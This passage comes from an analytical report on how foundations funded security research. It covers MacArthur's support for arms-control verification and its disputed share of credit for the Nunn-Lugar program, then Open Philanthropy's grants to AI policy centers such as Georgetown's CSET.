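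The federation, the main exception, received $100,000 a year, as much as Maryland or Michigan. Scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded it in 1945. In *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* (Spencer 1995), its leader, Jeremy Stone, called it the "action arm" of a movement whose educational arm was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ruth Adams had edited the *Bulletin* before she ran MacArthur's program, so the grant went to a sister organization of her old magazine. That doesn't make the federation a bad choice, since it had many Nobel laureates among its sponsors and a research fund chaired by Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist. But a group with no such connection would have had more trouble getting noticed.

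The foundation described the first grant vaguely, as a way to evaluate contributions to public understanding of security and to explore connections among different constituencies. The next grant, $200,000 in 1987 for two years, was partly to "develop an international network of scientists". That year the federation began joint studies with a committee of Soviet scientists on how to check compliance with new arms control agreements. MacArthur's description doesn't mention the Soviet committee, but the 1987 grant very likely helped pay for this work.

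One of the joint studies examined how far away a detector could pick up radiation from a nuclear warhead. Roald Sagdeev, who led the Soviet committee, wanted to disprove a Soviet academician's claim that detectors could find warheads from kilometers away. Von Hippel wanted to challenge American officials who had said that nobody could verify the dismantling of warheads. The group estimated that a detector could find an unshielded warhead from tens of meters away.

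### Measuring a Soviet warhead

The best-known result of MacArthur's spending outside the universities is a visit by American scientists to the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored in the Black Sea off Yalta, where they measured a warhead. The participants all date the visit to July 5, 1989. The foundation's own history wrongly gives the year as 1987 and the purpose as "joint measurements of possible nuclear weapons tests".

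Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, led the visiting team. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) traces the idea to a flight in the spring of 1988. Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, were returning from a joint demonstration in Nevada and discussing what to do next.

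The demonstration in Nevada belonged to an earlier project. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet academy agreed to show that seismic instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. American and Soviet seismologists ran three stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and in 1987 they set off non-nuclear explosions of ten and twenty tons nearby to show how sensitive the instruments were. Three members of Congress and a group of reporters watched. The MacArthur Foundation's *Natural Resources Defense Council* shows that the foundation supported this work from the start. The foundation's history seems to have mistakenly combined the seismic project of 1987 with the warship project of 1989.

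| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Federation of American Scientists | $300,000 | Public understanding of security issues |
| 1986 | Natural Resources Defense Council | $200,000 (listed twice) | Demonstrating ways to verify a test ban |
| 1987 | Natural Resources Defense Council | $350,000 | Seismic monitoring with the Soviet academy |
| 1987 | Federation of American Scientists | $200,000 | Public understanding; an international network of scientists |
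| 1990 | Natural Resources Defense Council | $150,000 | Joint arms control verification with the Soviet academy |

The warship project grew out of a dispute over sea-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear ones in the talks on long-range weapons. The United States, which was ahead in these missiles, replied that nobody could verify a limit because the missiles are small and the nuclear and conventional versions often look the same. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*, add that the US Navy refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships, or to confirm or deny which ones carried nuclear weapons. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to run joint experiments but had not done so.

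Cochran bought about $70,000 worth of germanium detectors after Velikhov assured him that he could use them on a real warhead. Some years later, von Hippel heard a story that Gorbachev had ordered the navy to provide the warhead despite strong objections from the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory. The Soviet side allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit. Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, managed to fit in some setup and calibration periods first and left with about 24 minutes of data.

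Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays at its own energies, which germanium detectors can measure very precisely. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported measurements from a detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead. They found the energies that belong to uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. They calculated that the same equipment could have identified both from about four meters away, which would help an inspector on deck but not one on another ship. Soviet helicopters with large neutron detectors picked up the warhead's plutonium from more than 70 meters. Shielding could defeat either method.

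The measurements also contradicted simplified models of warheads, which had predicted a strong signal from uranium-238 and little or none from uranium-235. The Americans found the reverse, because the uranium was highly enriched and had almost no heavy metal around it. They also found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have been making weapons from recycled reactor fuel.

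### Who paid, and what changed

John Holdren, a former member of MacArthur's board who later became President Obama's science adviser, said of the warship mission that "MacArthur cheerfully funded it" and that he didn't think anyone else would have. But in the acknowledgments of the scientists' paper, Fetter and colleagues thank the Ploughshares Fund, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Union of Concerned Scientists for their support, and don't mention MacArthur. MacArthur's list of grants to the NRDC includes none for arms control in 1988 or 1989.

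MacArthur could still have helped, through money left over from the seismic grants or a grant to somebody else. But its clearest contribution came earlier, when it spent at least $550,000 on the seismic project. Cochran and Velikhov learned to work together on that project, and without it Velikhov would have had little reason to promise an American environmentalist access to a warhead. The seismic project was a riskier investment than the warship visit, because in 1986 nobody knew whether the Soviet government would let Americans near its test site.

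Holdren also called the visit a landmark in the monitoring of weapons. It probably was one for physics, because the team published the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead, but its political effect is much harder to find. In September 1989, two months after the visit, American and Soviet officials agreed to set aside the cruise missile question and continue with the rest of the treaty. Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviets might take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships if the Americans did the same. Powell replied in December with three objections, including that no effective means of verification existed. In September 1991 President Bush announced that he was removing the American weapons anyway, and Gorbachev followed a week later. By Cochran's account, they did so without a treaty or any joint verification.

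### Could a university center have done it?

Most of the people involved came from universities. Besides Fetter, the team of five included Lee Grodzins of MIT and Harvey Lynch of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and the fifth member came from a national laboratory. A scientist from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, ran the NRDC's seismic field team. The federation's study of warhead detection also had authors from Maryland, MIT and Stanford. MacArthur was funding security work at all these universities, though nothing indicates that its grants paid for these scientists.

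Stanford also had a team working on cruise missile verification, and one of its members, George Lewis, went to the *Slava* as an observer. Four months later he published a paper on the subject in *Science*, with Sally Ride among his co-authors. In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, Cochran (1989) borrows Lewis's point that a crew apparently cannot move an assembled cruise missile below the deck of a surface warship without cutting through the deck. An inspector who knows this can concentrate on the launchers. Centers are good at this kind of research, and it cost far less than an expedition.

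The expedition needed an organization willing to annoy the US government. A month beforehand, the State Department briefed the team on why the government opposed the visit. The main reason was that the Navy feared Soviet inspectors would ask to board American ships in return. Fetter and colleagues stated in their paper that they had taken part as private citizens, not as representatives of their institutions. A university center acting under its own name would have had to answer to a president and trustees whose university held government contracts. It could still have agreed, since Stanford and Harvard had unofficial contacts with Soviet or Chinese specialists, but those contacts were meetings, and governments object less to meetings than to people taking measurements.

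Cochran thought the public side of the visit mattered more than the physics. He wrote that officials rarely pay attention to a report, however scholarly, but may notice scientists in the field with reporters and politicians watching. Three members of Congress came to Yalta, along with reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Centers seldom work like this, and their directors might reasonably worry about looking like campaigners. The visit seems to have changed little in the negotiations, so Cochran may have overrated the method.

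Private scientists working for an environmental group also had no access to secret warhead designs, and neither would scientists at a university center. Fetter and colleagues concluded that their measurements revealed nothing sensitive about the warhead's design, because many different designs would have produced the same readings. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California worked out the design by comparing the readings with a library of actual American warheads, which outsiders could not have done. Cochran was told that it was a two-stage design, and he thought the discovery did the Soviets no harm.

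## The Nunn-Lugar program: how much the centers can be credited

The warship visit produced good physics but little change in policy. Foundations that want to show their grants did change policy usually point to a law Congress passed two years later, in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Under that law, the United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. The program took the names of its Senate sponsors, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. It has been called Cooperative Threat Reduction since 1993.

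In a conversation published with colleagues, Benedict calls the program one of the biggest policy successes that MacArthur's grants contributed to. It is the best available test of whether money for university centers changed what a government did. Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, brings together the participants' memoirs and the later case studies. Soskis found the foundations' influence better documented here than in other cases he had looked at, but left open how much credit they deserved.

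### Cooperative security

Cooperative security is the idea that rival states reduce danger more effectively through joint measures and openness than through threats. John Steinbruner, who directed foreign policy studies at the Brookings Institution, developed it there with colleagues in the late 1980s. They proposed that the two superpowers shrink their arsenals and secure their nuclear technology openly enough for each to see what the other was doing.

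MacArthur was one of the main backers of this work. It made seven grants to Brookings between December 1984 and December 1989. The last paid $1 million a year for five years, five times the annual amount MacArthur was then paying MIT or any of the eight universities it funded in 1987 and 1988. The MacArthur money most closely connected with the Nunn-Lugar program therefore went to a Washington think tank. Brookings wrote that it had made the foundation's purposes "integral to our research planning". A grantee has reason to say this, but it fits the research that followed. The Carnegie Corporation, the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation and Brookings' own endowment also paid for the work.

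University centers became involved when Brookings formed a consortium with the centers at Harvard and Stanford and with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation. Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada also took part. Ashton Carter, a physicist by training, led the work at Harvard. At Stanford, William Perry's group studied whether the huge Soviet arms industry could help the civilian economy recover.

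The consortium's books came out too late to affect the law. Carter, Perry and Steinbruner published *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* in 1992, and *Global Engagement*, a larger volume edited by Janne Nolan, followed. Any influence on Congress in 1991 must have come through drafts, meetings and people. MacArthur continued to support the idea of cooperative security long afterwards. *Cooperative Security in Europe* (2012), an essay for a MacArthur-funded program at the University of Maryland, revisited its author's work at Brookings and, two years before Russia seized Crimea, described Europe as a zone of peace with a few hot spots at its edges.

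### From the coup to the vote

Nunn had long worried about the custody of nuclear weapons. In Budjeryn's interview *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017), he traces the worry to visits to NATO bases, the first during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. On a later visit, in the mid-1970s, officers told him in confidence about drugs, alcohol and low morale among the troops who guarded American nuclear weapons.

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners held President Gorbachev captive for three days. Nunn was in Budapest at an Aspen Institute conference, which he recalls Carnegie sponsored. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defense analyst at the conference, flew home as soon as he heard the news. When the coup failed, he telephoned Nunn and told him to come to Moscow. Nunn spent about three days there. He asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal while captive, but Gorbachev didn't answer.

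Nunn says he and his staff began working on the bill on the plane home. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. The two men combined their plans and put them into the annual defense bill. Their proposal would have let the Pentagon pay for humanitarian aid and for moving, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons. It would also have covered converting arms industries, cleaning up military sites, and training and housing officers leaving the missile forces.

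Nunn and Aspin proposed their plan at a bad time. A Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania, against a strong favorite, by campaigning on problems at home (Newman 2001, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*). Senator Alfonse D'Amato complained that the plan played Santa Claus to the Soviet Union, and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, called it foolish. Other members objected that they had not had a chance to debate it, which was true, because Nunn and Aspin had added it while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions of the bill. They withdrew it on November 13.

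Soviet officials were making the same case in Washington that autumn. The visitors included Kokoshin and Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy. Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country would have to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and had neither the money nor the facilities to do it.

At Harvard, Carter and three colleagues were finishing a study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. They described the whole Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons and argued that it could break down if republics seceded or public order collapsed. Carter's main point was that keeping weapons safe depends on people and institutions as well as machinery, so the system is only as stable as the society around it. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* recommended a U.S. program to help whatever governments emerged from the Soviet Union look after the weapons.

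On November 19 David Hamburg, the president of Carnegie, took Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to see Nunn and Lugar. Carter briefed the senators on the study, then stayed behind with three of their aides to draft a new bill. On November 21 he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for sixteen senators. Laura Holgate, his assistant at Harvard, had flown down with the analysis the night before.

Nunn and Lugar now asked for $500 million from the defense budget to deal with the weapons, and $200 million to airlift food and medicine. They presented the weapons money as spending on American defense, and left out the help for arms factories and retired officers. On November 25 the Senate approved the weapons money 86 to 8. (Carter and Perry's memoir gives the date as November 28, which was Thanksgiving Day.) The House agreed by voice vote. Congressional negotiators then cut the weapons money to $400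 million and the airlift to $100 million. President Bush signed the law on December 12, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Who paid for what

Carnegie paid for most of what happened in those last months, and MacArthur's share lies mainly in the years before.

| | Carnegie | MacArthur |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on cooperative security at Brookings | yes | yes, including $5 million in 1989 |
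| Consortium with Harvard and Stanford | yes | accounts differ |
| Seminars for members of Congress | yes | yes |
| *Soviet Nuclear Fission* | yes | accounts differ |
| Meeting of November 19, 1991 | its president arranged it | accounts differ |
| Senators' trip of March 1992 | yes | none found |

The most important disagreement is over who funded the Harvard study. Soskis says in his summary that both Carnegie and MacArthur did. Carter, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks at the 25th Anniversary of the Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2016), says that Carnegie funded him and Perry, and mentions no other foundation. Gloria Duffy, a former Stanford fellow who helped run the program in the 1990s, wrote in the Commonwealth Club's magazine that the money for the Harvard and Stanford team came "primarily" from Carnegie. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says it paid for the task force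 behind the study through grants to Brookings, and does not mention MacArthur.

The confusion may have arisen through Brookings. MacArthur's $5 million was supporting Steinbruner's work there at the same time, so some of that money could have reached the joint research without anyone at Harvard considering MacArthur a sponsor. But the evidence suggests that Carnegie paid for the study.

The surviving record may also understate MacArthur's role. Soskis had several of Carnegie's reports but couldn't find MacArthur's for the relevant years. The account most generous to MacArthur, a 2007 case study by Scott Kohler, seems to cite the foundation's internal reports. Kohler writes that both foundations helped arrange the November 19 meeting, but the participants credit Hamburg.

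Benedict recalls that experts supported by MacArthur began talking to Nunn and Lugar about cooperative security at a gathering for members of Congress "around 1992", but the law had passed before 1992. She may have been thinking of a trip in March 1992, when Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. After the trip, Congress added help for arms factories, cleanup and officers' housing, much of what Nunn and Lugar had left out in November 1991. Stanford's research on the arms industry probably influenced these additions more than it influenced the original law.

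With Carnegie, MacArthur helped to pay for the regular seminars that Dick Clark, a former senator, ran for members of Congress at the Aspen Institute. If the Budapest conference was one of Clark's, MacArthur may have helped to bring Nunn within a short flight of Moscow in the week of the coup. Nobody could have planned for that, but funding such meetings year after year makes lucky accidents more likely.

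### What the Harvard study added

The dates don't support a link as direct as the one in Carnegie's account, which says that the Harvard report "led to the development of" the law. Nunn began work on his bill in late August or September, and the report came out in November. The proposal that he and Aspin withdrew already included money to move, store and dismantle weapons. The final law covered much the same work and added a provision on safeguards against the spread of weapons. Carter and Perry themselves write that the senators and their staffs "were working on a similar scheme for joint action" when Carter arrived to brief them.

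Duffy says that the Harvard and Stanford scholars conceived the approach in 1990 and 1991. Sara Kutchesfahani interviewed many of the people involved for a 2010 thesis, which Soskis quotes at length, and one of them told her that the idea came from academics. These accounts don't necessarily conflict with Nunn's, since two groups looking at the same arsenal could easily have reached the same conclusion. Carter's former assistant told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the meeting to sell a particular program, and that Nunn's interest made the Harvard team work faster and with a clearer focus.

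A better argument for crediting the study is that it changed senators' minds. Soskis notes that the sources treat the first bill's failure as a kind of scientific control, because it came before senators heard Carter. Once they had heard him, a similar measure passed by 86 to 8, twelve days after Nunn and Aspin had given up on the first. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate turn so abruptly.

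A lot else changed in those twelve days, which weakens this comparison. The new bill had a senior Republican sponsor, cost less and concentrated on weapons. Its sponsors consulted other senators in advance. Intelligence officials and a former ambassador to Moscow had described deteriorating conditions to David Boren, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who then called for a truce between the parties on the issue. The earlier proposal never came to its own vote, so we can't tell from the 86 votes how many senators Carter won over. Some who voted for the bill had other motives. Carter watched the bargaining after his second briefing, and Nunn made him promise never to describe it.

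Soviet officials have the strongest competing claim to the credit. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees said that none of this would have happened without the Russians, and Lugar wrote something similar in 1999. Newman places the Soviet visits in the days after Nunn and Aspin withdrew their bill, which would make them a good explanation for the change of mood. Kutchesfahani dates Mikhailov's talk to about October 24 and the last of the visits to November 15. If she is right, senators heard the Soviet warning before the first bill failed and it wasn't enough to save the bill, so Carter's briefing would explain more of the change. Nunn and Lugar remembered Mikhailov visiting at about the time Carter briefed them, so the two messages probably reinforced each other.

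Newman, whose interviewees included Carter and several congressional aides, thinks it is unclear exactly how influential the study was. He suggests that it strengthened the convictions of senators who already favored the plan and helped persuade some undecided ones. Aspin mentioned the study's good effect at a hearing in December. Newman's cautious estimate seems about right, and even that is more influence than most academic studies have.

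Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, though almost certainly not as quickly, and that the delay could have left nuclear material insecure. But the program was slow to start anyway. The United States and Russia didn't sign a framework agreement for its projects until June 1992, and Nunn says it gained momentum only after Bill Clinton became president in 1993. A delay of two or three months might therefore have made little practical difference. Putting the bill off until 1992 was a larger danger, because aid to Russia was even harder to defend in a presidential election year. If the briefing helped Congress act before it adjourned for the winter, that may have been its main contribution.

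### Hamburg's introductions

Kutchesfahani's interviewees gave Hamburg much of the credit for bringing the experts and the senators together, and one called him the "principal instigator" of the November meeting. Hamburg, a psychiatrist, had led the National Academy of Sciences' Institute of Medicine and had worked with Soviet scientists since the late 1970s. He became president of Carnegie in 1982, and soon afterward he and the arms control specialist Jane Wales set up its program on nuclear war.

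Some of the people at the meeting already knew each other. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an essay on the people behind the program, quotes an oral history in which Hamburg describes a small steering committee on preventing the spread of weapons. Hamburg, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar were its five members, and they met regularly. By his account, this group saw the need to find out where the Soviet weapons were. Carter's team produced what Hamburg called a "quick and dirty study" within a couple of months.

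This is hard to reconcile with Carter's recollection that he had a study but no audience in power who shared his concern. Perhaps he was thinking of the rest of the Senate. Accounts of how Lugar joined also differ. Nunn's aide Richard Combs wrote that the briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to work with Nunn. Lugar said that he had been following the problem and had offered his help. Nunn has said that the law would never have passed without Lugar, so Hamburg's meeting was decisive if Combs is right. If Lugar is right, the meeting mainly gave two willing senators better arguments.

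As chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Nunn could have brought in experts without a foundation's help, and Carter, who had worked on nuclear command and control at the Pentagon, was an obvious person to call. Hamburg helped the senators get to know the experts beforehand. By November 1991 Carter and Perry had been meeting the two senators at Carnegie's events for years, and a senator with only a few days left before the recess is more likely to trust somebody he already knows. Hamburg had told members of Congress that the meetings were for getting the facts straight over the long term, and he admitted to researchers that their work might never be used.

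Nunn called Carnegie's role "indispensable" in his speech *The Nunn-Lugar Award for Promoting Nuclear Security*. He was accepting an award from Carnegie, so the praise may partly reflect courtesy. But he also gave a specific reason, that the report and Carter had helped overcome strong opposition in mid-November. Benedict and colleagues note that he has also spoken about MacArthur's contribution to the program's development.

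### A decade of building the field

The broadest claim for the foundations is that in the 1980s they paid for a community of experts who were ready when the crisis came. Soskis found this claim in many sources, but none with enough detail to check it.

The speed of the Harvard study is evidence for crediting the center. A team can survey another country's nuclear arsenal in two months only if its members already know the subject. Carter's co-authors included Steven Miller, a long-serving member of the journal's staff. The center's endowment presumably helped it keep such people.

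People from the centers then ran the program. Perry became deputy secretary of defense and later secretary. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for making the program work, and Duffy negotiated agreements with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan until Holgate took over her job. Nunn credits Perry's personal interest with giving the program its momentum. Clinton would have found other officials if these had been unavailable, and his first secretary of defense, Aspin, had supported the idea from the start. Still, it must have helped that the people in charge had already spent years thinking about the problem. This is the best-supported claim made for the university centers.

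The case for crediting MacArthur in particular is weaker. Duffy and Perry had arrived at Stanford before MacArthur's first grant. Ford had endowed both centers in the 1970s, yet these accounts hardly mention it, perhaps because it had lost interest in the subject by the time people were assigning credit. Carnegie paid for the research that Carter and Perry were doing in 1991. Of the institutions involved, MacArthur had made the biggest difference at Brookings, but Brookings's Steinbruner played a smaller part in the events of November than Carter did.

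MacArthur's spending on scientists outside the universities may have helped in another way. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a former congressional aide, recalls that Mikhailov was present in May 1986 when American scientists negotiated the seismic project in Kazakhstan that MacArthur supported. He became fond of Thomas Cochran, who led the American side. So when Mikhailov asked the senators for help in 1991, he had five years' experience of Americans who wanted to cooperate. Kokoshin had taken part in joint committees with Hamburg's circle, and his institute belonged to the cooperative security consortium. The Soviet warnings were therefore not wholly independent of the foundations' work. But Mikhailov did not campaign for disarmament, and he titled his memoirs *I Am a Hawk*. His ministry's need for money is enough to explain the trip.

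Paine's interview is mainly about another agreement, in which a university researcher's influence is easier to see. From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought uranium from Russian warheads, diluted for use as reactor fuel. For much of that time, this fuel produced about 10 percent of American electricity. Scientists had long known that dilution was possible. Thomas Neff of MIT, who understood the uranium market, worked out how to sell the material without disrupting the market. Paine says one would have expected such a detailed proposal to come from the government. He doesn't connect MacArthur with Neff's work, although he had spent a semester at MIT on a MacArthur fellowship in the 1980s.

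### Counting the warheads

In its largest claim, the MacArthur Foundation quotes Benedict as saying that "the result of this" was a fall in the world's warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700, a reduction of some 55,000. The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* (2016) reports that the program had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads, about a seventh of that reduction. Duffy's figure is more than 11,000, or a fifth, but she includes warheads that the program only helped to eliminate.

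Most of the remaining reduction has other causes, and it includes thousands of American warheads that the program didn't cover. Before Congress passed the law, Bush and Gorbachev had already announced that they would withdraw many short-range weapons. Newman notes that the short-range weapons in the other Soviet republics went back to Russia quickly and outside the program.

Benedict also says that the program deactivated more than 28,000 strategic (long-range) warheads in Russia. Kutchesfahani puts the whole Soviet arsenal, including short-range weapons, at 27,000, so Benedict's figure can't be right and may be a total for something else.

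"Deactivated" warheads were also not necessarily destroyed. The program paid to separate warheads from missiles, move the warheads to secure sites, and destroy the missiles, bombers and submarines. Newman explains that Congress wrote "nuclear weapons" into the law without saying whether it meant warheads or the missiles that carry them. Even senior officials took the term to mean that Russia would dismantle warheads with Americans at least watching. The Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early critique from a libertarian think tank, criticized the program for not fulfilling its purpose of destroying nuclear weapons and for spending money on things like officers' housing.

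The program's record is impressive even without the larger numbers. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left. In 1994 an American team removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs by Carnegie's estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that annual spending grew from $400 million to more than $1 billion. By 2016 the total had passed $15 billion, about three thousand times MacArthur's 1989 grant to Brookings. The grant would be a bargain if it deserved even a tiny share of the credit, so a foundation has a strong reason to claim a share.

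MacArthur has at times claimed less. Its announcement in NonProfit PRO, *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation*, says its grantees "helped develop the conceptual framework" for such programs. That fits the evidence well, since MacArthur paid for a good part of the early thinking about cooperative security, while Carnegie paid for the study and the connections that mattered in November 1991.

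A foundation that claims credit for the program must also answer for its consequences in Ukraine. Since Russia's attacks in 2014 and 2022, critics have argued that Ukraine's nuclear weapons were the one thing that might have deterred Russia. Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to give them up. Mariana Budjeryn, who has spent years researching the decision, thinks it was right. Ukraine could not afford to maintain the nearly 1,700 warheads on its territory, and most of its politicians at the time wanted to get rid of them, partly because they feared another Chernobyl.

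## University centers for AI safety and AI policy

Funders who worry about artificial intelligence hope that when a government urgently needs advice, it will find experts who already know the subject, as the Senate did at Harvard in 1991. The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported all four centers that most resemble the ones MacArthur backed.

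| Center | University | Began | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | £14.9 million | closed in April 2024 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | 2016 | about $17 million | second five-year grant near its end |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford until 2021 | 2018 | about $6 million or more | independent nonprofit in London |
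| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown | 2019 | $101.9 million | under an interim director |

The centers at Berkeley and Georgetown are the easiest to compare with those MacArthur funded. Berkeley's does technical research on making AI systems safe, and Georgetown's advises officials. The two Oxford groups also worked on AI policy, and their history shows how much power a university has over even a well-funded center.

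### Georgetown's $55 million

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University, in Washington, $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank inside the School of Foreign Service. In 2019 prices, MacArthur's first grants to Stanford, Harvard and MIT were worth about $600,000 a year each. Its whole opening budget for peace and security was about $60 million, slightly more than CSET alone received.

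Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted officials to have good advice when they did. It also shared a concern of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that national security officials think too much about staying technologically ahead, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. A country with the best technology can still suffer accidents with it, as well as what Danzig calls emergent effects, such as the First World War, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. Open Philanthropy thought a single-minded race for superiority could make both dangers much worse.

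Open Philanthropy also worried that the subject was so speculative that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that drawing attention to AI and security might bring on regulation too early. Its most specific worry was about losing Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. It said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

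Matheny left in 2021 to join the Biden White House, and Dewey Murdick, who had run data science, succeeded him. Open Philanthropy had given another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.92 million over three years. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, put the August grant about $3 million higher than the funder did and reported that the center could now support itself through 2025. CSET had survived Matheny's departure, the event its funder feared most, probably because he had recruited several experienced people at the start. Murdick had been a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, and others came from the CIA and the Pentagon.

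Stanford's center had benefited in the same way when William Perry arrived from the Pentagon. Like Perry, some of CSET's people went back to government. Besides Matheny, Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow who taught at Georgetown, became an AI adviser in the Biden White House. As with Perry, it is hard to know how much CSET added to careers that were already going well. Training students was one of CSET's stated goals, and by the time of the 2021 grant, more than 70 Georgetown students had worked there as research assistants and the center had published over 120 reports.

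CSET's best-known recent work, like the Harvard study of Soviet weapons, draws conclusions about a secretive military from whatever sources outsiders can get. Its researchers collected nearly 3,000 of the Chinese military's contract awards for AI-related goods and services, and found that newer commercial suppliers were winning contracts alongside the traditional state-owned ones. The chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China spoke at a conference that CSET built partly around the report. CSET says the work also informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports, though, as with most such claims, the evidence comes from the center itself.

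Open Philanthropy had worried about officials who were preoccupied with staying ahead, but much of CSET's work now concerns that. CSET's first spring symposium, in April 2025, was called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Washington's interests explain much of this, because a center that wants officials to listen has to answer their questions. CSET also still works on the funder's original subject. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on using AI to do AI research, which could make the technology advance faster than governments can respond, and it has promised more work in 2026 on the most advanced systems.

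### CSET after Open Philanthropy's grants

Very few centers have depended as heavily on one donor as CSET has on Open Philanthropy. In its first years, CSET's next largest known supporter was the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $3 million over three years from March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and $275,000 in October 2024 for the center as a whole. Together these grants come to about 3 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave.

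By 2025 the pattern had changed. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists everyone who gave that year, and the list includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, the Hewlett and NobleReach foundations, and the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

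Donors below the top band gave at most about $4.4 million in total. Open Philanthropy's grants, spread over 2019 to 2025, averaged more than $14 million a year. CSET therefore raised less than that average in 2025 unless Falls and Google together gave about $10 million. It may also have had money left from earlier grants, which a list of new gifts would not include.

Having more donors protects a center when one foundation changes its mind, which is what hurt MacArthur's grantees after 2020. It also brings in donors with an interest in the center's findings. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos each gave CSET between $15,000 and $100,000. Nvidia, which makes the chips whose sale to China CSET studies, gave less than $15,000. That is too little to buy much influence, and CSET says it takes money only from donors who respect its independence. But Google gave much more, and CSET also writes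 about rules for companies like Google.

CSET changed leaders while it was changing funders. Murdick left, and in September 2025 Georgetown appointed Helen Toner as interim director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET's founding team, and had studied China's AI industry in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. She was still interim director in April 2026, when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A center looking for both money and a permanent director is in a weak position, though CSET had hired a new director of analysis and set up its first advisory board.

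### Two small grants to Stanford's security center

Open Philanthropy also funded Stanford's CISAC, one of the centers that MacArthur had supported. It gave CISAC a $67,000 planning grant to explore projects on the risk of AI accidents during technological competition, when a country afraid of falling behind may use a system before testing it properly. This was almost certainly the September 2020 support mentioned in *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*, from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In July 2021 CISAC received another $365,361 to study hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear power has good reason to strike first.

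AI is an especially good subject for an old arms control center because it reopens the question of what makes a nuclear balance stable. If software became very good at finding hidden missiles, for example, a country might doubt that its weapons would survive an attack and feel pressure to use them early.

The two grants total about $432,000. That is less than a quarter of MacArthur's first grant to the same center, after inflation, and less than half a percent of what Georgetown received. Open Philanthropy had made a similar planning grant, of $118,307, to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It gave another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, $5.1 million over three years for work on AI policy. So for advice on AI and security, Open Philanthropy mostly funded a new university center and think tanks near the government, and gave little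 to the older university centers.

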